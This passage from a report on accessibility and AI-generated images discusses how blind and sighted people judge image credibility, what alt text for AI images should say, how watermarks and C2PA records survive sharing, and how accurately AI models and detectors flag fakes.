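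Sighted participants' average ratings were 0.56 points away from the experts', and blind participants' were 0.68 points away. The difference is small, but sighted participants judged largely by appearance and blind participants by the text. Sighted participants gave one page about organic food 2.73 because its colours looked old-fashioned and its layout amateurish, while blind participants gave it 4.00, the same as the experts. The blind group did worse on a FactCheck page that experts had rated 5, giving it 3.55 against the sighted group's 4.09. They had trouble getting an overview of the page because it had no headings and many images.

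Blind participants checked pages in many ways. Some read web addresses character by character to catch imitations, or searched for the author's qualifications. Six looked for signs that the writer was giving opinions rather than facts. Four trusted pages less if they had spelling and grammar errors, which no sighted participant mentioned. Participants in the email study still relied on spelling mistakes years later, but this clue is becoming less reliable because anyone can now have AI write clean prose.

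The study also found that blind participants tended to rate pages as more credible when they rated them as more accessible, although the correlation was weak (0.34) and they insisted that accessibility wouldn't affect how far they believed a page. Missing descriptions made some pages seem less credible, and images with informative descriptions left a better impression. A hoaxer could exploit this tendency, because software can now attach a careful description to any picture. Readers who reasonably take good alt text as a sign that someone took care over a page may then trust a fake more than they should.

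The title comes from a participant who was looking at a page full of pictures of a celebrity. None had a description he could trust, so he couldn't be sure they showed the star at all. He said it must be easier for sighted people to tell whether the page was credible, because they could see the pictures. He was probably right about those photos, but sighted people would also need a label for a convincing AI portrait of the same star.

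### Reading out what is already on the screen

In interviews by Ide and colleagues, sighted and blind participants differed most over watermarks, comments, descriptions and single-line labels. All of these are text that sighted people could read, so reading them aloud simply gives blind users equal access.

Reading out a misinformation warning is also a matter of equal access, even though the warning is a judgment. If sighted users can read that fact-checkers consider a photograph miscaptioned, a describer can repeat this and say whose judgment it is. Even a describer that reports only what sighted users can see will therefore sometimes have to tell a blind person that a picture is false.

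Much of the present gap is of this kind, and platforms could close that part by changing their code and automatic descriptions, whether or not a law requires the label. Blind users would still be exposed to everything without a label, and eight of the 12 posts had none from the platform. Instagram didn't require creators to label AI images, so a picture from another company's tool could go unlabeled if it carried no signal that Instagram could detect.

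If a describer always reads out "AI info" labels, a blind user may begin to treat a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. Sighted users can make the same mistake, so equal access alone gives the describer no reason to correct it. Equal access to existing labels may also offer little protection, since 10 of the 15 sighted participants didn't mention a single-line label without prompting, even in an interview about AI.

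## Alt text for AI-generated images

People who post pictures they made with AI could say so in the alt text, even if the platform adds no label. Das and colleagues asked people who make AI images and people who use screen readers what that text should contain. Participants disagreed about whether to mention that a picture is AI-made and whether to mention its errors, such as fused fingers.

### Four descriptions of each picture

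The researchers ran the study from March to May 2023 with 32 adults in the US. Sixteen were sighted people who made AI images and belonged to a network at the researchers' institution. Seven of them were unfamiliar with alt text. The other 16 participants regularly read alt text with a screen reader, but nine of them didn't know what AI images were. The researchers explained the idea first, using a picture of a couch made of potatoes as an example.

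Each creator sent in five pictures, each with the creator's own alt text and the prompt they had given the image generator. The researchers kept four pictures from each creator and added two descriptions of each picture. Two team members with long experience of alt text wrote one together, without reading the prompt, and a captioning model wrote the other.

Creators ranked the four versions for their own pictures from best to worst. The versions were unlabelled, though creators presumably recognised their own. Each screen reader user then ranked the versions for four pictures from a set of 32, with two users judging each picture. They had only the texts, and although they could ask whether a particular detail was accurate, they couldn't ask for a full new description.

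The table gives the average ranks, where 1 is best and 4 is worst.

| Version | Average length | Rank by creators | Rank by screen reader users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts' text | 403 characters | 1.59 | 1.91 |
| Creator's text | 216 characters | 2.00 | 2.09 |
| Captioning model's text | 47 characters | 3.22 | 2.97 |
| Prompt | 99 characters | 3.18 | 3.03 |

Both groups clearly preferred the two texts that a person had written for someone who couldn't see the picture. Creators ranked the experts' text above their own, although the difference was not statistically significant. Longer texts generally did better, but only up to a point. Participants wrote an "ideal" description of each picture, usually by editing one of the four texts, and the screen reader users' ideal texts averaged 271 characters, compared with 403 for the experts' texts.

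Screen reader users preferred very different descriptions. One picture showed an animal with a hamster's body and a bird's head. The captioning model produced "A painting of a rodent with a bird beak", while the experts described a parrot-otter hybrid down to the colour of its toes. One screen reader user chose the exact prompt as the ideal description. The other kept most of the experts' text but replaced its last sentence, about a name written in the corner, with "Image made by" and the name of the model.

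The captioning model's low rank is weak evidence about today's software. The model was state of the art in March 2023 but could write only one short sentence, and Be My AI was producing long descriptions by the time the paper came out.

The low rank for prompts probably still holds, because a prompt describes what someone asked for, not what the generator made, so it can't describe the generator's mistakes. Ten of the 64 prompts mentioned things that were missing from the picture, such as a white guitar, and one prompt was just "The meaning of life". Even so, Google's office software began using prompts as alt text in August 2023.

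### Saying that a picture is AI-made

Of the 32 pictures that both groups judged, 27 had a visible watermark from the image generator. The experts mentioned the watermark every time. Creators mentioned it in only five of their original texts, but in 16 of the ideal texts they wrote after reading the experts' versions. Most of them had apparently not thought of it, so image software could probably get many more creators to disclose AI use by asking them to.

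Screen reader users disclosed the use of AI in their ideal alt texts for 23 pictures, and creators disclosed it for 16. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because two screen reader users but only one creator wrote about each picture. The 23 include the hamster picture, for which one of the two screen reader users didn't mention AI.

Supporters gave several reasons. One screen reader user recalled a very realistic AI picture of Barack Obama and Angela Merkel dancing on a beach, and feared that unlabelled pictures could do harm. Another didn't want to post an image and "have no clue about a watermark that someone's talking about". A creator who had edited his own name into the watermark wanted both himself and the machine credited. Another screen reader user came very close to stating the parity principle: "Whatever's in the visual image should be in the alt text." That included any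 watermark and perhaps, if it was visually very clear, the fact that the picture was AI-generated.

A few screen reader users said they wouldn't pay attention to a watermark or didn't think the description needed to mention it. Some creators thought alt text should cover the subjects and actions in a picture, as did P12 in the Instagram interviews. But even people with no strong wish to hear about watermarks argued that descriptions should include them to give blind people equal access.

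A watermark read out literally may not tell listeners that a picture is AI-made. When the experts' text mentioned a model's name in the corner of a picture of a robot painting, one listener wondered if that was the robot's name. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of AI labels on social platforms, lists the watermarks its researchers looked for, including the Gemini sign and the words "Runway" and "Sora". A listener who hears only that "Sora" is written in the corner might take it for the photographer's name. Many sighted people wouldn't recognise it either, but those who do learn that the picture is AI-made. Describing it as "a watermark from Sora, an AI video generator" would let listeners learn this too.

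The study by Das and colleagues is seriously limited as a guide to fakes. The participants knew that all the pictures were AI-made, and many of the pictures were plainly fanciful, such as a phoenix flapping through space and turtles squeezed into a taxi. Participants were mostly deciding whether to credit the software behind a picture that was unlikely to fool anyone. Their support for disclosure might well be stronger for a realistic picture like the one of Aitana Lopez in the subway.

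However, in their ideal texts, screen reader users disclosed AI only for pictures where one of the versions in front of them had already mentioned a watermark (23 pictures). None of them added that the five pictures without a watermark were AI-made, although they knew this. They had only a few minutes for each text and were mostly editing existing versions, so this may not reflect a considered view. Still, their texts fit the parity principle better than the compensatory view.

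### Distorted hands and misspelt banners

The sighted creators and blind screen reader users were less keen than the experts to mention errors. The experts described errors in 12 pictures and, for five of them, said the AI model might be responsible. One error was a banner at a mouse's birthday party that read "KIRRY ARIHOA". Creators described errors in ten pictures and attributed them to AI in four, but only in the ideal texts they wrote after seeing the experts' versions. Screen reader users judged four pictures for which at least one text reported an error. Their ideal texts kept the error for three of these pictures and never attributed it to AI.

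One creator thought an extra finger was worth mentioning because "It might tell you that this image is not real". Another pointed out that people sometimes share AI pictures because the mistakes are funny, and alt text that leaves out the mistakes loses the joke. A screen reader user who wanted to make images for her own brand needed to know about errors in the images before she chose one to post.

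Others found such details distracting. One screen reader user called them "useless verbosity". The experts noted that the turtles' taxi had a checkerboard pattern where its number plate and logo should have been, but a creator objected that this was just a glitch and didn't deserve so much emphasis. Errors are also hard to put into words. A creator's description of the mouse's party included a cake that "melts into a squashed present", and a screen reader user couldn't work out what that would look like. A describer may need several sentences to help listeners picture an error that a sighted person sees at a glance.

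Creators also tend to describe what they meant to make. The experts couldn't tell what the thing under the cake was, so they called it an "object", but its creator insisted on "present" while admitting that it didn't quite look like one. Another creator rejected the experts' "alpaca" because he had asked for a llama. Neither meant to mislead, but describing a misshapen thing as what it was supposed to be hides some of the error from the listener. Screen reader users often preferred a vaguer word that was certainly true. Given texts that variously mentioned a flamethrower, a bat and a weapon, one user chose "weapon".

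Knowing the creator's intention sometimes helps to tell mistakes from deliberate features. One picture of a hand came from the prompt "15 fingers on a hand", so the extra fingers were deliberate and the mistake was that some had fused together. Nobody could tell that from the picture alone.

One screen reader user, judging a picture of flowers shaped like signing hands, was happy to hear that the hands were unusual and had no clearly recognisable palms or fingers. He objected to the experts' further statement about an AI model: "to me, that's just opinion." Snyder's rule and parity both support his distinction. The description should include the fused fingers, whether or not it explains them, but a short one can leave out the taxi's missing number plate, which few people would notice. In a news photo of a protest, though, even small garbled writing on a placard deserves a mention, because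 it may be the best visible evidence that the protest never happened.

Parity doesn't settle the question of origin in the same way, because a picture's origin often isn't visible, as Pavão's experiment showed.

Information about a picture's origin also tends to come from different sources than information about its errors. Any careful describer can notice that a hand has six fingers, but only the creator, or software with access to a reliable record, can be sure that the picture is AI-made. The creator may also be the person least interested in pointing out its flaws. It would therefore work better to ask creators for the origin and an independent describer for the errors than to expect either one to provide both.

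Some errors are easier for blind people to recognise than for sighted people. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), pairs of blind and low-vision people heard alt text for ten AI images of an assistive device and decided which images a company should never show its users. One text described a device with small metal tactile dots and a screen on top showing the Google homepage. If the description is detailed enough, someone who reads with a braille display every day can judge that device better than most sighted people. Describers that mentioned only the errors sighted viewers notice would leave out some that blind listeners are best able to catch.

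### Where to put the origin

A statement of origin could go at the end of the description, before it, or in a separate field that the listener opens on request. For the subway picture, the three versions might read:

- **At the end:** "A model stands against a black pillar in a subway station. The image is AI-generated."
- **Before:** "AI-generated image. A model stands against a black pillar in a subway station."
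- **In a separate field:** The alt text is "A model stands against a black pillar in a subway station." A field called "Origin" contains "AI-generated. The woman is fictional, according to the account's profile."

Das and colleagues recommend putting the statement that an image is AI-generated at the end of the alt text, so that people can skip it when they don't need it, for instance in a gallery where every picture comes from the same generator. They suggest adding "possibly" if the person writing the alt text only suspects that the image is AI-generated.

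This works better with short descriptions. The subway text takes about four seconds to say at an ordinary speaking pace, so most listeners will hear the end. A text as long as the experts' takes about 25 seconds, and some people will skip the end. Putting the statement first avoids this problem, but people scrolling through a feed of AI art would hear the same words before every picture.

The statement's length is a weak objection, since "The image is AI-generated" is only four words. Getty's *Alt Text*, a guide for the museum's digital books, says that fewer than forty words are typically enough for an illustration. The IPTC, which sets standards for the data that news organisations store in photo files, recommends a couple of sentences and notes that some software warns writers after about 250 characters. A full description of the mouse's melting cake could use up most of either allowance.

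Both guides also tell writers not to repeat nearby text, because a screen reader reads that too. This matters in newsrooms, which usually put AI labels in captions. The Associated Press, for example, lets its journalists use an AI-generated illustration that is the subject of a story if the caption clearly labels it. Alt text that followed the guides would then omit the image's origin, which is fine as long as the caption stays with the image. But the IPTC's format stores alt text inside the image file, so the image can be copied to another website with its alt text but without the printed caption. For a realistic picture, making sure the label isn't lost is worth having blind users hear "AI-generated" twice.

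The advice against repetition doesn't cover labels placed over a picture, because a screen reader can't read them. The Markup (2024) published a screenshot of an edited photograph from the Prince and Princess of Wales, which Instagram had blurred and labeled "Altered photo/video", and included those words in the alt text. The BBC, the New York Times and others published the photo with marks showing where it seemed to have been edited. Once a newspaper has marked the errors, every sighted reader can find them, so parity requires the alt text to say where they are, even if they were subtle before.

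A separate field could explain how AI was used without lengthening the alt text. A sighted participant interviewed by Ide and colleagues complained that a vague AI label left it unclear whether the person in a post was real or had just edited their photos. The IPTC's standard already has separate fields for alt text, a longer description, the type of source, and the AI system and prompt used to make a picture. IPTC guidance also includes a standard list of source types, including several for machine-made media, which the C2PA standard has adopted.

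Listeners have to open the field, however, and people who don't suspect a picture have no reason to. The notice that YouTube hid behind a "more" button had the same weakness. Das and colleagues add that it isn't clear how well tools for checking a picture's origin work with screen readers. The field is therefore a poor place for the only warning, though it works well for details. For realistic pictures on a public feed, it is probably best to start the alt text with "AI-generated image" and put the details in the field, with a setting that lets people who browse a lot of AI art turn off the opening words.

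Recent advice from accessibility organisations is mostly about descriptions written by AI. James Madison University's *AI Generated Alt Text* tells staff to treat AI text as a draft, because the software can't reliably infer why an author chose a picture. AFB's 2025 essay cites Das and colleagues and says that AI-written alt text should be identified as such, but doesn't recommend this for AI-made pictures.

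Some software already follows that advice. Adobe's page-layout program InDesign adds "Description generated by AI" to the alt text it writes, according to CreativePro's *InDesign's Auto-generate Alt Text Feature Needs to Change*. If AI also made the picture but the alt text labels only the description as AI-generated, a listener might reasonably conclude that the picture is a photograph.

Image generators have begun to write alt text as well. Adobe Research's *Adobe Firefly's alt text* (2026) announced in June that Adobe's generator, Firefly, now describes each picture it makes, where users previously got their own prompt back. The example description of a mushroom in a forest includes the damp moss, a pinecone and the tone of the scene. The announcement doesn't mention pointing out errors in the pictures, which blind creators would want to know about when choosing between them. It also doesn't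 mention labelling the pictures as AI-generated. The creator already knows this, but Adobe hopes the feature will lead more people to publish alt text with their work, and their audience may not know. Firefly could add "The image is AI-generated" to every description without having to detect anything, because it made the pictures itself.

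## AI describers that judge authenticity

Unlike Firefly, an AI describer usually receives pictures that it didn't make. To find out whether AI was involved, it can look for signs such as waxy skin or a sixth finger, as a sighted person would, or read a hidden mark that the generator left in the file. Judging by appearance misses some fakes and wrongly flags some real pictures. A hidden mark is good evidence when software finds one, but many fakes don't have one.

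### How a picture gets its hidden marks

Suppose someone uses ChatGPT to make a picture of two leaders shaking hands at a summit that never happened. OpenAI puts two marks in the file. The first is called Content Credentials and follows the C2PA standard:

1. OpenAI's software writes a record into the file, which can include the tool that made the picture and when.
2. It adds a cryptographic signature, which ties the record to that picture and identifies OpenAI as the signer.
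3. If someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds the change to the record and signs it.
4. Checking software reads the record and tests the signatures. If someone altered the picture without updating the record, the check returns an error.

The second mark is SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind. The generator changes the pixels too slightly for people to see, and detection software looks for the resulting pattern. The watermark carries much less information than the record, but it is part of the picture, so it goes wherever the picture goes. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company added SynthID in May because file records are easily lost.

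The table shows what usually happens to each mark, going by what OpenAI and Google tell their users.

| What happens to the picture | Content Credentials | SynthID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone shares the original file and the platform keeps its data | Survive | Survives |
| A platform strips the data when someone uploads the file | Lost | Usually survives |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost | Usually survives |
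| Someone converts the file to another format | Often lost | Usually survives, but may be harder to detect |
| Someone crops or compresses the picture heavily | Often lost | May become undetectable |

Screenshots are a particular problem for blind users. If an app won't share a picture, a user may give an AI describer a screenshot instead, which doesn't keep the picture's credentials. The watermark may still be there, but Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for its Gemini app, tells people to crop a screenshot tightly around the picture for the most accurate result. That is hard to do without seeing where the picture ends.

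The companies' checks also cover different pictures. ChatGPT's images now carry Google's type of watermark, SynthID, but Gemini recognises it only in content from Google's own tools, and OpenAI's checker looks only for marks from OpenAI's tools. A describer that used one of these checks would miss the other company's pictures unless some other record survived. It would also miss anything from a generator that adds no mark. People can run Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1, for example, on their own computers, where no company can supervise what they make, and a careful hoaxer can choose a generator like that.

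When a check finds a mark, the describer has to report it accurately. OpenAI warns that a mark shows only that one of its tools processed the picture, not how much the tool changed. If someone used ChatGPT to brighten a genuine photograph of their sister, the describer could accurately say that an OpenAI tool made or edited the image, but calling it fake would be badly misleading.

Hidden marks can also help show that a picture is genuine. Google's Pixel 10 phone attaches Content Credentials to photographs as it takes them, and according to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*, Instagram will start labelling pictures with this kind of record. A describer that read the record could tell a blind person that a picture came from a camera, which would help reduce the needless doubt that frequent AI warnings create. But most genuine photographs have no such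 record, so its absence isn't a reason for suspicion.

### Receipts, notices and screenshots

A describer that finds no mark can still judge a picture by its appearance. *SynCred-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on the kinds of picture people treat as evidence. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT Image 2 to make 600 fake documents and screens, 100 in each of six categories: news pages, official notices, social media and chat screens, certificates and receipts, charts, and exam papers. They gave many of the fakes signs of ordinary handling, such as scanner shadows, fax noise or the glare on a photographed monitor. To measure false alarms, they collected 450 real images of the same kinds, editing some to get enough faxes, crops and other less common styles.

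They then asked 15 general AI models whether each image was AI-generated, and tested six programs built to detect AI-generated images. These are some of the results, along with those of 20 university students who judged a sample of the images.

| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hive AI (a commercial detector) | 75.2% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 4.0% |
| Students, judging individually | 60.2% | 35.8% |
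| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.3% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.5% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.5% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 86.3% | 79.6% |

Llama 3.2 has the highest hit rate here but is the least useful for judging authenticity, because it labeled nearly everything AI-generated. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than the students on both measures. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely labeled a genuine document as fake, but they failed to detect almost nine in ten fakes.

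The models' explanations for their misses are worrying. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called a fake photograph of a presentation real with a confidence of 0.97, citing the projector glare and the heads of the audience. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted a similar picture with a confidence of 0.95, citing its "perfectly legible and coherent" text as difficult for AI to produce. Qwen Plus called a fake television news broadcast real with a confidence of 0.98, citing sharp text and screen glare. Legible text was decent evidence that an image wasn't AI-generated a few years ago, but GPT Image 2 produces it routinely. Of the explanations for all missed fakes, 66.1% mentioned an orderly layout or template.

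The models did worst on photographs of screens, with an average hit rate of 18.1%. Glare and blur make flaws look like the result of a bad photo. Blind people who use a describing app will often take real photos like these. If someone points a phone at a fake notice on a laptop, the app receives a genuine photograph of something false. Asking whether the photo is AI-generated is then the wrong test, because the correct answer, "no", will mislead the user about the notice.

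These fakes would also sound convincing in any competent description. A describer would read out the heading, date and reference number that make the notice persuasive, and might add that the page looks scanned. Sighted people see the same details, and the students did poorly too.

Checking for hidden marks might have worked much better on these images. OpenAI now puts both of its marks in pictures from GPT Image 2, so a check of the original file could find a mark that GPT-5.4 would probably miss by looking at the picture. Yang and colleagues recommend stronger checks of this kind.

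### Newer models and portraits

AI models quickly got better at detecting fake portraits during the summer of 2026. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* tested 19 models on the 66 real photographs and 132 fakes that Kim and Kim had used to test people. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes and the share of real photographs identified correctly. In June, the best models did about as well as people in their twenties, who scored 88.5%. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%.

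Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 fakes but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI-generated. GPT-5.6 Sol missed about 13% of the fakes and called only one real photograph AI-generated. The models ranged from Llama 4 Maverick, which accepted nearly every picture as real, to Claude Opus 4.8, which called 68% of the real photographs AI-generated. The paper concludes that the best models now tell real pictures from fakes better than people do on this task, but are worse at setting how much evidence to require before calling a picture fake. Human participants called real portraits fake about as often as they missed fake ones.

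The models' answers were also less consistent than their scores suggest. The researchers gave each model four labelled examples before it started. When they tried five other sets of examples, about a quarter of the answers changed at least once, although some of the changes were random variation. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell to 84.5% with one set. A blind person who asks about the same portrait twice could therefore get different answers.

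A listener also cannot rely much on the reasons a model gives. The models often cited overly smooth skin, which went with higher accuracy on AI-generated portraits but a drop of 77.6 percentage points on real ones. Mentioning smooth skin mostly showed that the model had judged the portrait to be AI-generated, whether or not it was. A blind person who wants to dispute a warning can therefore be given a plausible reason for a wrong verdict.

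Results also depend heavily on the generator. *Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) tested six somewhat older models on faces from seven generators. GPT-5.2 did best, with an average accuracy of 78.8%. Faces from Google's Gemini 3 were hardest, and the six models averaged 50.4% on them, about what guessing would give. The study found no statistically significant advantage for models judging pictures from their own company's generator. Gemini's ability to identify Google's pictures comes from a watermark detector, and a describer without one can't make up for it by examining the picture more closely.

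### A thousand images, fifty of them fake

A describer has to work on ordinary collections of pictures, where fakes are probably much rarer than in these tests. Suppose a blind person comes across 1,000 images and 50 are fake. The share of warnings that are right is then:

*(hit rate × 50) ÷ (hit rate × 50 + false-alarm rate × 950)*

In the video study by Chen and Goh, people caught 72% of the fakes and wrongly suspected 21% of the genuine videos. If a describer with those rates checked 1,000 images, 50 of them fake, it would flag 36 of the fakes and about 200 of the genuine images. Only about 15% of its warnings would be right, even though its accuracy on a test with equal numbers of fake and genuine images would be about 76%.

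The table repeats the calculation for some of the AI judges, and for a describer that only reads hidden marks.

| Judge, and what it judged | Fakes flagged (of 50) | Genuine images flagged (of 950) | Warnings that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, videos | 36 | 200 | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5, portraits | 50 | 216 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, documents | 35 | 38 | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, portraits | 44 | 14 | 75% |
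| Hive AI, documents | 38 | 9 | 81% |
| Hidden-mark check (assumed rates) | 25 | 0 | 100% |

The rows come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show which judge is better. The last row assumes that half the fakes have a mark that software can still read and that no genuine photograph has one.

False alarms matter so much because there are 19 genuine images for every fake. Claude Fable 5 catches every fake, but most of its warnings are still wrong. For at least half of a describer's warnings to be right, its false-alarm rate can be at most a nineteenth of its hit rate, or 3.8% for a describer that catches 72% of fakes. Fable 5 did better on average with other example portraits, but even if it still caught every fake, only about a quarter of its warnings would be right.

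The estimate that 75% of GPT-5.6 Sol's warnings would be right is uncertain, because it rests on a single false alarm among 66 real portraits. With so few portraits, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 8%, in which case only about 36% of the warnings would be right. However, a trial run at the model's highest reasoning effort produced no false alarms. These are July models, and newer ones may well do better.

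The hidden-mark row also depends on its assumptions. Suppose 19 of the 950 genuine photographs, or 2%, carry a mark because someone touched them up with an AI tool. A describer that announced "this is fake" whenever it found a mark would be right 25 times out of 44, or 57%. If it instead said "an AI tool made or edited at least part of this image", it would be right all 44 times.

How often a describer's warnings are right depends as much on the proportion of fakes as on the describer. Half of the blind shopkeeper's photographs are fake, so even a describer with the human accuracy rates from Chen and Goh would be right in 77% of its warnings. In a family album where one picture in a thousand is fake, GPT-5.6 Sol's warnings would be right about 5% of the time. The same describer should therefore volunteer a verdict more readily for the shopkeeper's photographs than for the album.

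This is a serious practical problem for the compensatory view. A describer that matched human judgment and announced its verdicts on a feed would give a warning for nearly one picture in four, and most of those warnings would be wrong. Its user would have good reason to turn them off, losing the 36 correct ones as well. Mentioning only the visible cue does less harm when the picture is genuine.

### When the describer says nothing

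Every describer in the table except Claude Fable 5 misses some fakes, and listeners may take the lack of a warning as a sign that the picture is genuine. On average, a picture without a warning is less likely to be fake. With the hidden-mark check, 25 of the 975 images without a warning are fake, or 2.6%, compared with 5% of the whole collection. But a hoaxer who picks a generator that adds no marks will never trigger the warning, so for the pictures most likely to do harm, the lack of a warning is very weak evidence of authenticity.

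Experiments show that people take a missing label as a sign that an image is authentic. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed Instagram-style posts to people in Germany and found that labels on some AI images made the unlabelled images seem slightly more authentic. This effect was about a fifth as large as the labels' effect on the labelled images. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same pattern in two experiments with political news posts and a total of 11,044 participants.

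A fifth could matter because a feed can contain many more unlabelled pictures than labelled ones. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, also found that the effect extends from pictures to the claims they accompany. They had 1,354 people judge whether news posts were true, with and without AI labels in use. The labels made people less likely to believe false claims with AI images, as intended. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI images. Some participants seem to have relied on the label to decide what was true.

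None of these experiments tested blind people or spoken descriptions. The effect could be stronger for blind listeners, since sighted participants could inspect an unlabelled picture themselves. It could also be weaker, because many blind people have learned to distrust automatic descriptions.

Once a describer has warned its user about a few fakes, the user has reason to expect a warning about the next one, and may take silence as a sign that a picture is real. A describer that never comments on authenticity largely avoids this problem, because its silence means the same for every picture. This is an advantage of the parity principle, but platform labels create the same problem whenever a describer reads them out.

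One answer is for the describer to explain what it can't detect, but explaining this only once, when someone sets up the app, may not be enough. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier research on misinformation warnings in which unlabelled items still gained credibility after participants had been told how the labelling worked. Repeating "no AI mark found, but this may still be AI-generated" after every picture would be intolerable. A reasonable compromise is to say it when the user asks about authenticity, or when a picture without a mark is presented as news of a major event.

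Google and OpenAI differ in what they tell users when a check finds no mark. Gemini's help page says that if it doesn't detect a SynthID watermark, Google's AI didn't create or edit the picture. That statement is too strong, because the same page says the watermark may become undetectable after many alterations. OpenAI is more careful. Its checker gives no definite conclusion when it finds nothing, and its help page lists reasons why an OpenAI picture might have no detectable mark, including its age and what people have done to the file.

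### Old photographs and false events

Both methods look for signs of AI, so neither helps with the old photograph of a flooded subway station passed off as last night's storm. A model that inspects the photograph will correctly judge it real. Its Content Credentials might even confirm that it came unaltered from a camera, which would make the false caption more believable. Credentials that include the date could expose the lie, but only if the camera recorded them and they survived reposting.

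*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing that never happened. The post carried an AI label, but the authorities still detained the person who published it for spreading a false report. A describer that read out the label would have told blind users that the video was made with AI, but not whether the bridge had collapsed. Knowing an image's origin can be enough when the image is the only evidence for a story. Google's watermark detector helped to debunk a story about a US senator in hospital that rested entirely on a supposed photograph.

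For the flood picture, a describer has to search for where the photograph came from. A reverse-image search looks for other copies of a picture online, and an older copy with a different caption may show that the new caption is false. *EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that works roughly as a fact-checker would. It inspects the picture, finds and reads related images and pages, and then checks the picture again for details that the search showed to be important. It has to decide whether the facts support the situation shown, regardless of whether AI made the picture, so an AI illustration of a real event can pass and a real photograph in a false context should fail.

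One test covered 1,527 images and used several AI models to run the searches. Without search, GPT-5.5 had a balanced accuracy of 75.9%, but only 3.7% of its answers gave sufficient evidence. With search, 50.5% of its answers did, but balanced accuracy rose only to 78.1%.

Better reasons still help, because a blind listener can look up a claim like "a newspaper published this photo in 2019, about a flood in another city." But even with search, GPT-5.5 rejected 16% of the pictures that the facts supported. In the collection of 1,000 images, about 19% of its warnings would be right. A describer would do better to report an earlier copy when it finds one than to give a verdict on every picture.

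In this test the systems had only the picture, without a caption. A describer working on a web page can also read the caption, which should make its job easier, because a phrase like "last night's storm" gives it a date to search for. Searching takes time and isn't worth doing for every holiday snapshot, but it would be useful to offer when someone is reading the news.

### What Gemini, ChatGPT and Be My AI do

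Google has most of the parts of an image describer that could warn people about AI pictures. On Pixel 9 and later phones, TalkBack can describe an image automatically when a blind user reaches it in a supported app, according to Google's *Use image descriptions in TalkBack*. Google also has a SynthID detector, which people had used 50 million times by May 2026. But Google presents the detector as a tool for people who already have a question and ask Gemini, Search or Chrome something like "Is this AI-generated?" A blind user who hears an automatic description would therefore still have to be suspicious enough to ask whether the picture is AI-generated.

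Gemini also limits each person to roughly ten image checks in 24 hours. That is plenty for checking one doubtful photograph, but a blind person scrolling through a feed could use them up in a few minutes. When the detector can't give a clear answer, Google's help page suggests inspecting hands, teeth, shadows and backgrounds for errors, which blind users would need a describer to do for them. The page also suggests a reverse-image search and checking the file's data, which are more useful to them.

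Google explains that, for videos, Gemini scans for the SynthID watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" to write a reply. If the reply is "this appears to be AI-generated", the listener needs to know whether it is based on a watermark, which is good evidence, or only on something like odd lighting, which could be a false alarm. Replies such as "SynthID detected" and "it looks artificial to me, but I found no watermark" would make the difference clear.

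OpenAI checks authenticity on a page separate from the ChatGPT conversation. Users upload a file there, and the page reports whether it found a signed C2PA record, a SynthID watermark or neither. ChatGPT doesn't process a picture's original metadata, so a user who wants to check the C2PA record has to know that the page exists, save the picture and upload it.

Be My AI's users can ask whether anything about a picture looks artificial. Be My Eyes' *Be My AI Image to text assistance* says they can call a volunteer if the answer doesn't satisfy them. A volunteer can describe a strange hand well, but may only be able to guess whether a convincing fake is real. Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI* says that the app can't describe faces for users in Illinois, for legal reasons, so they won't hear about waxy skin or mismatched earrings in a portrait.

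Apps like this could read hidden marks without building their own detector. OpenAI lets developers add its check to their software, free within usage limits, and Google has begun offering businesses a detection service that covers its own pictures and those of other popular generators. A describing app could run a check on every picture it receives and mention the result only when it finds something. For a complete check, the app would have to send the original file, because a resized copy may already have lost its credentials.

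## How blind users check what an AI describer says

A false warning that a photo is AI-generated causes more trouble for a blind user than for a sighted one. Suppose an app wrongly warns a man that a photo of his sister's kitchen is probably AI-generated. A sighted man can recognise her kettle and ignore the warning, but a blind man has to phone her, ask someone else to look or remain unsure.

Sighted people have less of an advantage over blind people in rejecting a wrong warning when a picture shows something unfamiliar, such as a stranger's broken mug, because looking at the picture doesn't help them much.

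Missing a fake has a cost too. If the listener will act on whatever the describer tells him, a warning is worth giving when:

*chance of a fake × cost of believing a fake > chance of a genuine picture × cost of disbelieving it*

Suppose the blind shopkeeper who gets photographs of damaged goods loses a $20 refund when he believes a fake, and $60 in trade when he turns away an honest customer. If he responds to a warning by turning the customer away, the warning is worthwhile only when the picture is more than 75% likely to be fake. If he instead asks the customer to post the broken mug back, this takes $2 of his time and exposes any fraud. Asking saves him $20 whenever the picture is fake, so a warning is worthwhile when the chance of a fake is above 10%.

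A describer therefore needs to be much surer that a picture is fake before it warns people who have no easy way to check. It usually has no information about how much harm a mistake would do, while the shopkeeper has a fair idea. That is a reason to tell him how likely the picture is to be fake, explain why, and let him decide.

### Daily use and harmful errors

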